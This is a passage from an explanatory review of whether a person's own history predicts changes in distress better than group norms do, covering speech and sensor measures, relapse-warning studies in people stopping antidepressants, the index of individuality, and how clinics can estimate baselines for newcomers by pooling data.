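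Lin had one interview per person and so compared people with each other, not with their own past, which limits what the study can show about personal baselines. The study is also limited because it tested the model against self-report. Someone who plays down their distress in both the interview and the questionnaire would count as a success for the model, so the correlations can't show that analysing speech corrects for reporting style.

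Online posts provide the repeated observations that single interviews lack. The introduction to *The 10th Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology* (2025) describes a shared task in which 14 teams read people's posts as timelines. The teams scored well-being in each post from 1 to 10, marked passages that reflected adaptive (helpful) or maladaptive (harmful) states of mind, and summarised how the writer's state changed over time. A service could use scores like these to compute a personal baseline.

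Soni, Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Who We Are, Where We Are*, entered two kinds of model in the task, using the timelines of 30 people with 199 scored posts. One used the person's earlier posts as context for each new one. The other used psychological traits estimated from the language, such as resilience, and features of the situation, such as adversity or the presence of other people. The second did better in the official test. Thirty people are too few to settle whether a personal history improves accuracy, but the result suggests that a model needs information about what was happening when someone wrote a post. The models had to predict scores that annotators assigned from reading the posts, and Soni and colleagues question how far anyone can infer a person's state from language alone.

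### Voice, sleep, movement and typing

A phone or wristband can record hours of sleep, distance walked, typing speed or pauses in speech without asking the person anything. This makes it easier to collect the 50 or so baseline days that the smoothing method needs and avoids the problem of someone choosing mild words, though it reduces privacy. But while a higher distress report means more distress, at least by the person's own account, a higher step count could mean agitation, a new dog or recovery from an injury.

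In *Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment*, Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga (2026) set out how software might compare such signals with a person's own past without reading too much into them. In their made-up example, the same reading is three standard deviations above one person's normal level and one below another's. The first result shows only that the reading is unusual for that person, not whether they are better or worse.

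They also warn that software shouldn't treat a missing measurement as a neutral one. If someone leaves their phone in a drawer, their step count is unknown, not zero. If a camera loses track of a face, it hasn't recorded a blank expression. When the data are poor, the system should ask for another measurement before anyone refers the person for help or reassures them. People may stop charging or wearing a device when they are struggling, so the gap itself is worth asking about.

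Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga propose a design for testing but present no participant data. They say nobody has yet established that personal baselines work better across neurodevelopmental assessment. Sensors for people who can't speak are also at an early stage. *Pain assessment in non-verbal children with neurocognitive impairment* (Shaban, 2026) describes a system for infants that combines facial muscle activity, heart signals, sweating, blood oxygen and brain activity. Shaban calls it promising but still investigational.

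### Comparing like situations

Behaviour depends on circumstances. In Lin's larger group, the question a person was answering accounted for about 11% of the variation in the simple similarity scores, while who the person was accounted for about 4%. A baseline built from one kind of conversation could therefore flag a change just because the next conversation covered different topics.

A context-conditioned baseline deals with this by comparing an observation only with earlier ones made in similar circumstances. Suppose a postman averages about 9,000 steps a day on his five working days each week and 3,000 on his two days off, with a standard deviation of 1,000 within each type of day. Across all days, his mean is about 7,290 steps and the standard deviation is about 2,890.

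| | Steps | Against all his days | Against the same type of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day off | 3,000 | −1.5 SD | 0 |
| A working day | 5,000 | −0.8 SD | −4 SD |

The pooled baseline makes an ordinary day off look more unusual than a working day on which he walked just over half his normal distance. With the context-conditioned baseline, the working day looks more unusual.

Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga suggest that designers decide what counts as a similar situation before they test the system, so that they can't keep redefining "similar" until the results look good. They suggest using the pooled baseline when the system has too few matching observations. They also want anyone who reads the output to see the context, because a separate baseline for one carer's shifts could otherwise hide distress that the carer causes, as the weekend baseline did for the woman with a violent partner.

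This is an example of their broader warning that a personal baseline is "descriptive rather than normative". It summarises what someone has done before, which may not be healthy or what they would choose. Owen's "content" column could describe a man with constant toothache on one of his better days. Shaban notes that caregivers sometimes underestimate chronic pain and overestimate acute pain, which would make sense if they come to see long-standing pain as part of someone's character.

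### Behaviour can hide distress too

Some autistic people camouflage, meaning they suppress or disguise autistic behaviour to pass as non-autistic. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga point out that this makes the behaviour less visible but doesn't necessarily make the person feel better. Repetitive movements such as rocking help some autistic people regulate themselves, so a system that counted less rocking as progress might reward someone for giving up a way of coping.

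A personal baseline corrects for camouflaging, as it does for a constant reporting style, if a woman always hides the same amount of distress. But if she hides more as she feels worse, the observed change is too small and may be zero. A baseline can also produce a false alarm. If she finds friends with whom she can stop pretending, she may rock more and make less eye contact, and a system trained on her camouflaged behaviour may flag a deterioration when she is more at ease.

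Distress can also go unseen when nobody is deliberately hiding it. Shaban reports early studies in which autistic children showed no obvious reaction, such as grimacing or pulling away, to painful procedures, although their heart rates and levels of endorphins (chemicals the body releases under stress) rose. Heart rate could be a sign of distress in such cases, but it also rises with excitement and exercise.

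Still, changes in behaviour can be a sign of illness. Messerer and colleagues cite a study by Carr and Owen-Deschryver of people aged 4 to 21 with developmental disabilities, in which self-injury, aggression and tantrums were more common on sick days than on well days. A carer who sees an unusual outburst therefore has good reason to look for an illness before treating it as bad behaviour.

### When words and behaviour disagree

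If someone reports more distress than usual and also behaves differently, a carer has good grounds for acting, even without knowing the cause. The agreement between report and behaviour is weaker evidence if both are drawn from the same words, as when a model uses a person's messages to confirm the distress described in those messages.

If someone reports distress but behaves as usual, the report should stand. A calm face is weak evidence against it, as the autistic children who didn't grimace show. Shaban treats self-report as the preferred method wherever a child can give one, and notes that about half of children with borderline to moderate cognitive impairment can use a number scale. Carers should therefore try asking the child before assuming they can only rely on behaviour.

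The harder case is someone who says they are fine while their behaviour has changed. The change justifies a question, because they may have a simple explanation, such as a new shift pattern, or they may have learned to report little. A service that overrides their answer puts its own guess about a step count above the person's account. If it drops the matter at once, though, it may miss someone who needs to be asked twice. It can reasonably mention the change, ask what the person makes of it and check again later. If neither words nor behaviour have changed, this shows only that the person is much as they were, which for someone like Carla may still be bad.

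When a person can't answer, carers who suspect pain can test this by treating it. HIGN's *Try This Dementia 2* (2020), a guide for nurses, advises asking family or usual caregivers whether crying out or restlessness differs from the patient's customary behaviour. Its advice for suspected pain is to look for other causes and consider a painkiller for a limited time, measuring pain before and after. Improvement supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, since the drug may have made the patient drowsy or the problem may have passed by itself. A lack of improvement is even less conclusive if the treatment was too weak. One of the nurses who worked with Goodall and colleagues remembered doctors prescribing paracetamol to a man with a fractured jaw.

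## Whether personal baselines outperform group norms

A personal baseline takes weeks of reports or careful observation to build, while a group norm, the usual range of scores in some population, is available on the first day. The extra work is worthwhile only if a person's own past is a better guide to their distress than other people's scores. That depends on how much people differ from each other and how much each person varies over time.

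### When an average describes nobody

Suppose people who text their friends often are, on average, less distressed than people who rarely do, but one woman texts her friends most on her worst days. An app that applied the group pattern to her would treat a burst of messages as a good sign. The group pattern is correct as a comparison between people, but judging her distress requires knowing how her own texting changes with it.

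A pattern found across people is certain to hold within each of them only under a condition called ergodicity. *Statistics is not measurement* explains that the variation between people at one time has to match the variation within one person over time. Everyone would have to follow the same pattern, and that pattern would have to stay the same. The idea comes from physics, and according to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, the psychologist Peter Molenaar seems to have been the first to apply it to this problem.

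Distress doesn't meet the condition, since people have different usual levels and their lives change. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives the example of cortisol, a stress hormone. People with mood disorders have higher cortisol on average, but when researchers followed 30 individuals over time, the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a wider 2018 test by Fisher and colleagues, who analysed six samples. People who felt more fear than others also avoided more, but the link varied much more within individuals. One subgroup showed no link, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

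*Statistics is not measurement* concludes that differences between people are uninformative about changes within a person. This is too strong as practical advice. Although exact ergodicity almost never holds for living things, only a small share of the people in Fisher's samples showed the reverse of the group pattern. The theory explains how a group norm can mislead, but researchers still have to measure how badly it misleads for each kind of score.

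### The index of individuality

Medical laboratories have a simple measure of how well a norm is likely to work:

index of individuality = variation within a person / variation between people

Laboratories express both within-person and between-person variation as a standard deviation in percent of the mean. Flatland, Baral and Freeman (2020), in *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation*, give the customary cut-offs for the ratio of within-person to between-person variation. Below 0.6, each person's results stay within a narrow part of the population range, so a result can be abnormal for that person and still fall within the population range. Above 1.4, people resemble each other and the population range works well. Some recent veterinary work inverts the ratio, so readers have to check which version an article uses.

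*Routine serum creatinine measurements* reports, for example, that creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, varies by 6.0% within a person and 14.7% between people, which gives an index of 0.41. Suppose healthy adults average 80 micromoles per litre. The two sources of variation combine to √(6.0² + 14.7²), or 15.9%, so about 95% of healthy results fall between 55 and 105. A result of 90 is normal by that range. But if a man's usual value is 65, 95% of his results should fall between about 57 and 73, so a result of 90 may mean his kidneys are failing.

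The doctor could also notice the problem from a single earlier result, because the man's creatinine has risen by 38% since then. A laboratory described in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* calculated that, if nothing has changed, two creatinine results from the same person should differ by more than 19% only about 1% of the time.

Until recently, few researchers had checked whether such personal values last for years. Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, used 20 years of routine blood counts from outpatients. Each person's results varied around a set point, a stable value of their own, and the variation within a person was 30% to 70% of the variation between people. One patient's white cell count usually stayed between 4.5 and 8.1 thousand per microlitre, so a count of 10 thousand would be high for this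 patient even though it is within the hospital's normal range of 4.5 to 11.0 thousand.

Foy and colleagues compared patients' white cell set points from 2002–2006 with their worst result in 2007. The highest death rate over the next year, 6.9%, was among people with a high set point and a low new count. The next highest, 4.5%, was among people with a low set point and a high new count. For nearly all the blood measures, a result outside the patient's own range was associated with a higher risk of death than a result outside the hospital's range. The study used past records, so it can't show that patients would live longer if doctors switched to personal ranges.

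In the journal version, *Haematological setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* (2025), the risk of dying within ten years also varied by more than five percentage points between apparently healthy adults with different set points. A value that is usual for someone can therefore still be a bad sign.

### How much history it takes to beat a norm

A low index favours personal baselines, but a baseline made from a few reports is also noisy. Suppose a clinic wants to predict the next report of someone whose usual level of distress hasn't changed. Day-to-day variation will cause some error whether the clinic predicts the group average or the mean of the person's last n reports. Using the group average adds error from the person's usual distance from that average, while using the personal mean adds error from the noise left in that mean. If the reports are independent, the personal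 mean gives the smaller typical error when the index is below √n.

The table shows the typical error of each prediction, measured in standard deviations between people.

| Index of individuality | Group average | One earlier report | Mean of seven earlier reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.17 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 1.4 | 1.72 | 1.98 | 1.50 |

At an index of 0.4, predicting from one earlier report instead of the group average halves the error. At 1.4, one report predicts less accurately than the group average, and even a week of reports is only modestly better. Distress measures may fall anywhere in this range. *Person, Population, Mechanism* reports that Fisher and colleagues found up to four times as much variance within individuals as in groups. If that held for a distress score, the index would be 2, and a clinic would need more than four past reports for a person's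 own mean to predict better than the group norm.

Benjamin and colleagues found that people in the same demographic group differ a great deal in how they use scales. These differences limit how much a norm for the person's own group would narrow the gap between group norms and personal baselines.

In sports concussion testing, personal baselines have not clearly outperformed group norms. Many teams test athletes' memory and reaction time before the season so they can compare a player's scores after a blow to the head with the same player's healthy scores. Based on the table, one possible reason for the disappointing results is that a single pre-season test is a noisy baseline. If a player's scores vary between sittings about as much as players differ from each other, subtracting the old score gains nothing. Practice may also improve a player's second score, which can hide a real loss, and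 some players deliberately underperform at baseline.

### Warnings before a relapse

For distress, the most direct evidence comes from people who stopped taking antidepressants while reporting their moods several times a day. One was the man in the 239-day study, whose ratings of restlessness and low mood gave different amounts of warning when tracked separately. Schat and colleagues averaged his ratings of feeling restless, irritated and down, and computed his baseline from the 41 days before his dose began to fall. After smoothing, this average first crossed the control limit on day 13 of monitoring, more than ten weeks before he relapsed on day 86.

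The alarm would have left enough time to pause the dose reduction. But it came less than two weeks after the reduction began, so the reduction itself may have caused it. One case also can't show how often the same alarm occurs in people who stay well.

*Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* reports that, in a pilot study of seven people, restlessness rose more than two months before depression returned in both participants who relapsed, and didn't rise significantly in the other five. For a larger study, the researchers published their analysis plan in advance and followed 41 formerly depressed people who were coming off antidepressants. Participants answered questions five times a day for four months, and the first 28 days served as their baseline. Depressive symptoms returned in 22 people, and 19 stayed well.

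Three papers tested different warning signs on data from these 41 people. *Real-time monitoring* tracked restlessness alone. *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023) tracked several groups of emotions and repetitive negative thinking, such as worry. *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* (2024) added the spread of each person's ratings, since moods might become more erratic before a relapse. In the table, sensitivity is the share of people with recurring symptoms whom the method flagged, and specificity is the share of people who stayed well whom it did not flag.

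| Warning sign | Flagged, of 22 with recurring symptoms | Flagged, of 19 who stayed well | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in restlessness | 15 | 5 | 68% | 74% |
| Rise in negative thinking | 18 | 8 | 82% | 58% |
| Rise in stress, irritation and restlessness combined | 10 | 2 | 45% | 89% |
| Greater spread of ratings (range across measures) | 5–8 | 0–3 | 23–36% | 84–100% |

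Negative thinking caught the most recurrences and raised the most false alarms. A wider spread of ratings rarely gave a false alarm but missed most recurrences. It also tended to flag different people than a rise in the average did, so for most of the emotions, tracking both detected more recurrences than tracking the average alone. A service could use negative thinking to trigger a friendly message, where a false alarm does little harm, and require a sign that gives fewer false alarms before changing someone's medication.

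Of the 15 people with recurring symptoms whose restlessness rose, ten crossed the limit at least a month before the recurrence, early enough for the alarm to be useful. The method missed seven other people who relapsed, so only ten of 22 would have had a month's warning. The results in *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* were also less robust with fewer than five reports a day, and five a day is a lot to ask of somebody for four months.

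The percentages are rough because the study had so few participants. The 95% confidence intervals for restlessness run from about 47% to 84% for sensitivity and from about 51% to 88% for specificity. Three-quarters of the people flagged for restlessness relapsed, but so did more than half of all participants. The share of correct alarms would be lower where relapse is less common. In a service where 10% of people relapse over the same period, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 22% of alarms correct.

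These results come closest to a direct comparison of level and change. During the first month, people who later relapsed were no more restless on average than people who stayed well (p = 0.86), and their depression scores were also similar. Ranking everyone by restlessness at the start would have been almost useless for predicting relapse, while the later rises distinguished the two groups better than chance. The comparison was uneven, though, because the personal method used three more months of reports. A fairer test would apply a single cutoff, calculated from everyone's scores, to the same later reports.

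*Real-time monitoring* also compares the accuracy of personal monitoring with that of published models that predict relapse from patients' characteristics, such as their history of depression, and rates personal monitoring as comparable or slightly better. The figures come from different samples, so they support the view that personal monitoring is competitive but don't establish that it is more accurate. The two approaches could be used together, with a model identifying who is at high risk and personal monitoring showing when that risk rises.

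The three papers also analyse the same people, so they are not three replications. Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, studied 37 formerly depressed people who were stopping antidepressants. They looked at a different sign, which is that moods vary more and carry over more from one moment to the next. In April 2026, *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* still called the control-limit results "carefully optimistic" and tested its new methods on simulated data and the 239-day case. It also questioned whether to trust an alarm that soon disappears. There still seems to be no independent test in new patients.

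### Predictions that only repeat the usual score

*Personalised depression forecasting using mobile sensor data and ecological momentary assessment* (Kathan, Harrer and colleagues, 2022) describes software trained to predict a person's depression score from phone data and daily questions. The study recruited 65 people with symptoms of depression who were using a digital treatment for about eight weeks. A general model, trained on everyone together, missed the end-of-day score by 1.062 points on average. Standardising the data separately for each person reduced the error by 25%, to 0.801 points.

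Forecasting the next day's score was harder. A model that combined layers shared by all patients with layers specific to each patient cut the error from 1.539 to 1.349, which was still higher than the general model's error in estimating the current day's score. Kathan and colleagues also report that personalisation made the models fairer between groups of patients, which matters because a general model often works better for some groups than for others.

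Later work is mixed on how much a personal history adds. For example, the better of the two models that Soni and colleagues built for social media timelines didn't rely on a person's earlier posts. Researchers have also begun to use personal baselines to decide when to offer support. *Detecting warning signs* cites a study by Elmer and colleagues that used control limits to trigger support as soon as someone's reports departed from their baseline.

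DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) warned in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* that an improvement over a general model can still be misleading. They found that guessing each person's own average can account for more than 80% of the variance in some mood measures. That guess never changes, so it can't show that a person has got worse.

For example, suppose Ada's daily reports vary around 2 and Ben's around 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their combined reports have a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from the difference between the two people. A program that always predicts 2 for Ada and 6 for Ben accounts for 80% of the variance, with a typical error of 1 point. A program that predicts 4 for both has a typical error of 2.24 points. The first program looks more than twice as accurate, but it still predicts 2 on a day when Ada reports 5.

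DeMasi and colleagues used phone locations to predict daily stress or happiness in two groups, one of 15 students and one of 31 people connected with a university. The algorithms seemed to work well mainly because they predicted each person's average. In a review of similar studies, about 77% compared their algorithms with a guess based on the whole population, which is easy to beat.

Their remedy is a measure called user lift:

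user lift = error from guessing the person's average − error of the model

A model with a typical error of 1 point for Ada and Ben would have a user lift of zero, even if it were much more accurate than the population guess. DeMasi and colleagues want researchers to calculate the lift for each participant and test whether the average is above zero. The 25% improvement that Kathan and colleagues achieved is hard to interpret by this standard, because they measured it against a general model rather than each patient's usual score.

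The relapse alarms pass a version of this test. A program that always predicted people would be at their usual level would never raise an alarm, so its sensitivity would be zero. The alarms flagged up to 82% of the people who relapsed, though there were also some false alarms.

If a person's average accounts for 80% of the variance in a mood score, the index of individuality is √(20/80), or 0.5, which is below the cut-off of 0.6. The stable differences between people that make simple predictions look accurate are therefore also a reason to judge changes in mood against the person's own past.

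### Which comparison suits which decision

A personal baseline is better than a group norm for judging whether and when someone has changed. The evidence is strong for blood tests and promising but thin for depression. Using a personal baseline assumes either that people differ from one another on the measure more than each person varies over time, or that there are enough past reports to average out the noise. A clinic deciding which existing patients to call this week would do well to look at change from each patient's own baseline.

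A group norm is more useful for deciding whether someone's usual state is bad, because comparing them with their own baseline shows only changes from that state. Medicine sometimes uses neither, relying instead on an absolute threshold, a value that warrants attention whatever the person's history. Coskun (2024), in *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data*, gives the example of diabetes, which doctors diagnose at a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or higher. A man whose fasting glucose has been 140 for years is at his personal baseline but still has diabetes. Coskun would like such limits to be derived from people's own data where possible, but acknowledges that nobody can collect hundreds of results from each patient.

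Group norms are less useful for judging a person's level of distress than for judging a glucose level, because a distress score depends partly on how the person reports distress. When two people's usual scores differ by four points, a low index of individuality shows that the difference is stable, but not whether one of them suffers more or just reports more. None of the relapse studies tested whether group correction would help with this, since they compared personal change with starting scores and patients' characteristics.

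If the norm for distress were 4, a clinic that compared patients with that norm would notice Ben's usual 6, while a clinic that used personal baselines would notice only Ada's rise. Neither would notice Carla, whose score of 2 is below the norm and the same as always.

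## What to do when a person has no history

A clinic often has to judge someone's distress on the day they first ask for help, when it has no past reports for comparison. The period before a person has enough history for a usable baseline is called the cold start. If a baseline takes about 50 days of reports, the cold start lasts at least seven weeks. It begins again when a person moves to a new clinic or their service deletes their history.

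Meanwhile, the clinic can borrow from other people's reports, ask what is usual for this person, or take each report at face value.

### Borrowing from other people's reports

Partial pooling estimates a person's usual level as a weighted mix of their own mean and the mean of a group:

estimated usual level = w × own mean + (1 − w) × group mean

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Here n is the number of days the person has reported, τ is the standard deviation of usual levels across people, and σ is the standard deviation of one person's reports from day to day. The formula gives more weight to whichever mean is likely to be closer to the person's usual level. The error variance of the person's own mean is σ²/n, which shrinks with every report. The error variance of the group mean stays at τ², because it comes from how much people differ from the group.

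Schat and colleagues estimated these quantities from ratings of negative emotions on a 0–100 scale. The group mean was 12.57, τ was 7.93, and σ was 4.53 for a typical person. These figures give the person's own mean a weight of about 0.75 after one day, 0.86 after two and 0.96 after seven.

The weight rises this quickly because people differed from each other more than each varied from day to day. The index of individuality is 4.53/7.93, or 0.57. On a measure with an index of 2, the person's own mean would have a weight of only 0.20 after one day and 0.64 after seven.

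Pooling reduces the error on average but can increase it for a particular person. The healthy participant from the earlier examples had a two-week mean of 22.72, but their first two days averaged 15.48. Mixing in the group mean lowers the estimate to about 15.1, which is slightly further from the two-week mean.

The formula also assumes that each day's report is independent of the last. If reports on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3, seven of them carry about as much information as four independent ones, and the weight after a week should be 0.93 instead of 0.96. A bad patch that lasts all week is a bigger problem, because the formula then treats seven reports of the bad patch as good evidence of the person's usual state.

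A clinic can pool the day-to-day spread in the same way. This helps with someone like Carla, whose own reports never vary and so can't be used to set a workable control limit. However, the pooled spread may be too wide for a person who uses only a small part of the scale, so that a real rise stays under the limit.

### A test with two to seven days of reports

Schat and colleagues tested pooling on people with short histories. The group data came from 762 people in five earlier studies. The people to be monitored were 145 participants in a sixth study, who received ten prompts a day for two weeks. Nobody included had a diagnosed mood disorder, and everyone had answered at least 75% of their prompts. The researchers estimated each participant's usual level and spread from their first two to seven days, then compared these estimates with the values from all 14 days.

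The estimated means correlated with the 14-day means at 0.84 after two days and 0.96 after seven, with or without pooling. Without pooling, the estimated spreads correlated with the 14-day spreads at only 0.36 after two days, but at 0.81 after seven. Pooling raised the two-day figure to 0.50 and left the seven-day figure unchanged.

The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of each estimate, in points on the 0–100 scale.

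| Days of history | Usual level, own reports only | Usual level, pooled | Spread, own reports only | Spread, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

From the third day on, a person's own mean was closer to the 14-day mean than the pooled estimate was. Pooling gave a more accurate spread throughout, because estimating a spread takes more reports than estimating a mean.

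The 14-day values include the days used to make the estimates, so all these errors look smaller than they are. If the days were independent, a seven-day mean would typically be about 30% closer to the 14-day mean than to the person's true usual level. The overlap also favours the unpooled means, because the 14-day mean is itself an unpooled average that includes some of the same reports. Pooling may therefore improve estimates of the usual level for more days than the table suggests.

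Schat and colleagues then used real baseline data to simulate a month of monitoring for each participant 10,000 times. In each run, about half of the simulated people had a simulated relapse, becoming more distressed at the start of the month, and the rest stayed the same.

When people had seven days of history, pooling increased sensitivity to a small rise (0.25 standard deviations in single reports) from 0.67 to 0.72. Specificity was similar, at 0.54 with pooling and 0.55 without. Both methods detected a rise twice as large in nearly everyone after six or seven days of history.

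Limits based on the 14-day values caught 99% of the small rises. This is a best case because the simulated reports were generated from those same values, but it suggests that pooling makes up for only a small part of the missing history. Schat and colleagues recommend pooling when a false alarm does little harm, such as when it leads only to a follow-up question.

### Whose reports to borrow

Pooling uses information from other people, called a prior. Here the prior is a group norm, which a personal baseline was meant to replace. The norm's influence fades as the person's own reports arrive, whereas group correction keeps adding the same amount. But on the first day the estimate depends entirely on the group norm, and choosing the wrong group can make it too high or too low.

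Suppose a woman's reports usually average 30 on the 0–100 scale, with a standard deviation of 4.53. The smoothing method described earlier should give her a control limit of 32.5. The table shows the limit she would get if the prior came from a less distressed population (mean 12.57) or a more distressed one (invented mean of 45). It assumes both populations have the same spreads and her own days average exactly 30.

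| Days of history | Limit with the less distressed prior | Limit with the more distressed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.1 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 30.1 | 34.6 |
| 7 | 31.7 | 33.2 |

With the less distressed prior and no history, two ordinary days would set off an alarm. After two days of history, the limit is still almost level with her usual score, so false alarms would be common. With the more distressed prior and no history, she could get 17 points worse without an alarm. Even after two days of history, a lasting rise of one standard deviation would take her reports to 34.5, just under the limit.

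Schat and colleagues saw a mild version of this. Their 145 participants had a mean of 19.10, well above the 12.57 of the people who supplied the prior. When the researchers instead took the prior from the other participants in the same study, sensitivity was lower and specificity slightly higher. The prior from the less distressed group was worse for estimating people's usual levels but better for detecting simulated rises, which would be expected if it set the limits too low. A high detection rate therefore doesn't show that the prior suits the people a service monitors.

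Some of the gap between 12.57 and 19.10 came from the questionnaires. The sixth study's questionnaire covered 14 feelings, including tiredness and exhaustion, while the earlier ones covered three to five. A service that borrows data collected with different questions may mistake the effect of those questions for a difference between populations.

A prior from the general population also works badly for people who have learned to report little distress. Someone who usually reports 3 would start with a limit of 15.1, about five times their usual score, so during the cold start their distress could rise a long way before anyone noticed. People who word things strongly would get most of the false alarms.

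A prior from the person's demographic group can help when they have no history. Pooling is meant to predict what a person will usually report, so it needs to include their reporting style, whereas group correction is meant to remove it. If veterans tend to report little distress, a prior from other veterans gives a new veteran a lower limit, so a rise is detected sooner. But the advantage is small if people within a group differ almost as much as people in general, as Benjamin and colleagues found for the use of scales. If group membership explained a tenth of the variance in usual levels, for example, the prior would be only slightly better centred, and the weight on a person's own first report would fall only from 0.75 to 0.73.

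The prior would have more influence if it used more informative details about the person. If age, personality and self-esteem together explained half of the variance, the weight on the person's own mean would be about 0.6 after one day and 0.91 after seven. Schat and colleagues suggest adding such details, partly because they worry that a few early reports can outweigh the prior too soon. A stronger prior helps if the person's first week was unusual, but it will mislead the clinic for longer if the person is unlike others with the same details.

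The prior can also be distorted if the people in the group were distressed themselves. Schat and colleagues note that people with past depression may report more distress on average even when well, and suggest using data from similar people. This would reduce false alarms, but if those people were still somewhat depressed, the same lingering distress in a new patient would look normal.

Another option is to use data from people who behave similarly. *Cluster-based Approach to Improve Affect Recognition from Passively Sensed Data* (2018) grouped people by their behaviour because two weeks of data might be too little for personal models. Models that used these groups predicted negative feelings better than one general model.

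Later results are less encouraging. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OAK-Mind*, predicted whether students' depression and anxiety scores had improved, stayed the same or worsened over at least 50 days. They adapted an older method that gives more weight to results from students with similar behaviour. The adapted method was right 31–37% of the time across four tests, and in every test it did worse than always guessing the most common outcome, which was right 35–45% of the time. The original method might have done better, and predicting a change is harder than predicting a usual level. Still, the result shows that people who move and sleep alike don't necessarily become distressed at the same times.

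Simon and Chetouani (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*, tested an approach closer to partial pooling. Their software used wristband signals from 15 people in a laboratory to classify each person's situation as neutral, stressful or amusing. It classified 84.0% of one-minute recordings correctly without personalisation, 78.9% when it also used the most similar recordings from other people, and 87.3% when it could use the person's own earlier recordings as well.

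At the start of a session, all the recordings that the software used came from other people. The share from other people fell to about 30% as the person's own history grew, but rose again to about 70% on average when the person first moved to a new kind of situation. The software can therefore go back to relying mostly on other people's recordings even for someone with a long history, for example after a bereavement or on a first night in hospital. Simon and Chetouani used no demographic data and warn that such data can introduce bias when used as a substitute for individual differences.

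These studies support using a broad prior that fades quickly rather than a demographic one, unless a clinic can show that the demographic prior better predicts its own patients' reports. The evidence for borrowing data from people with similar behaviour is mixed, and the clinic would have to observe a new patient for a while before it could identify similar people.

Software can also judge a newcomer without estimating a baseline. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, trained a model to distinguish posts in anxiety forums from posts in general ones. Using a user's first three posts, it scored 88.4% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 89.3% for the main model. But the "users" in the comparison group were strings of posts by different people, because the data didn't identify who had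 written them. Even a perfect version of this model would only estimate how anxious a newcomer sounds compared with other people, so it couldn't show whether they have got worse.

### Asking what is usual

The quickest way to get a baseline is to ask the person for one. A nurse can ask Ada how bad she feels today, from 0 to 10, and then what she would have said in an ordinary week. If Ada answers 5 and 2, the nurse has a change of +3 on the first day. As with past reports, the subtraction removes her reporting style, provided she uses the scale the same way for remembered distress as for present distress.

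A remembered score can go into the pooling formula like any other report. If people's memories of their usual score are typically wrong by 4.5 points on the 0–100 scale, a remembered score is about as informative as one day's report and should get about three-quarters of the weight, with the rest going to the group mean. If memories are typically wrong by 8 points, it should get about half. A service could measure this error by asking newcomers for their usual score and comparing the answers with their later reports from stable periods.

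The bigger risk is that people misremember in a consistent direction. Someone who feels terrible today may remember last month as worse than it was, which makes the change look too small. Concrete questions about last month may help, such as how they were sleeping, whether they were going to work and whom they saw. The nurse should also ask when the person last felt well, because "usual" may describe years of distress, though someone like Carla may have no better period to remember.

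*Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (2024) describes an audio-streaming platform that lets new users choose favourite artists and languages. The platform uses these choices alongside their listening history for a few months, then drops them. A clinic could likewise ask new patients to recall their usual level of distress, and use the answer alongside their reports for the first few months. But only some new users complete the platform's questions, and it relies on demographic and other fixed details for the rest. A clinic that did the same would judge the people who find it hardest to talk about distress by their demographic group.

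A partner, friend or carer can say what the person was like before, which is especially useful when the person can't answer. They can describe what they saw, such as missed meals or cancelled plans, better than they can guess a score. Their own way of describing distress will affect their account, and they may have reasons to hide how distressed the person is. If the person can speak for themselves, the clinic should ask them in private and get their permission before contacting anyone else.

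When a person has no history, a clinic could estimate their reporting style from how they rate distress in fictional cases, though this compares the person with other people instead of with their own past.

Taking the report at face value is the simplest option, and often a sensible one. Marking down a newcomer's 8 out of 10 would mean assuming, without evidence, that they exaggerate. A low score is less reliable than a high one, because some people have learned to underreport their distress. The clinic can therefore accept a high score and follow up a low one with questions about sleep, safety and daily life.

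Some answers call for action whether or not they are unusual for the person, so no baseline is needed. Franzen and Lenferink (2025) studied bereaved people in *Exploring reactivity effects of self-monitoring prolonged grief reactions in daily life*. If a participant had recently made a plan to end their life, the researchers referred them to their doctor and gave them details of suicide-prevention services.

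Taking reports at face value works less well when a clinic has to ration help. In the earlier example of two patients and one free appointment, it favours the patient who feels less distress. Asking both patients about their usual scores may show that one has got worse, but it won't show which feels worse now.

### The burden of daily reporting

Collecting a baseline takes effort from people who may already be struggling. Franzen and Lenferink asked participants up to 17 questions five times a day, which took one to two minutes each time. At that rate, a 50-day baseline would take about four to eight hours. Participants answered 67% of the prompts over two weeks, and 78% of participants answered at least half.

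Frequent questions about distress might also worsen it, or relieve it by helping people understand their feelings. Franzen and Lenferink tested this with 184 Dutch adults who had lost someone three to six months earlier. They randomly assigned 90 people to report their grief for two weeks and 94 to wait. Afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in symptoms of prolonged grief, post-traumatic stress or depression. The estimated difference in grief was 0.8 points on a scale from 10 to 50, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a small effect in either direction is still possible.

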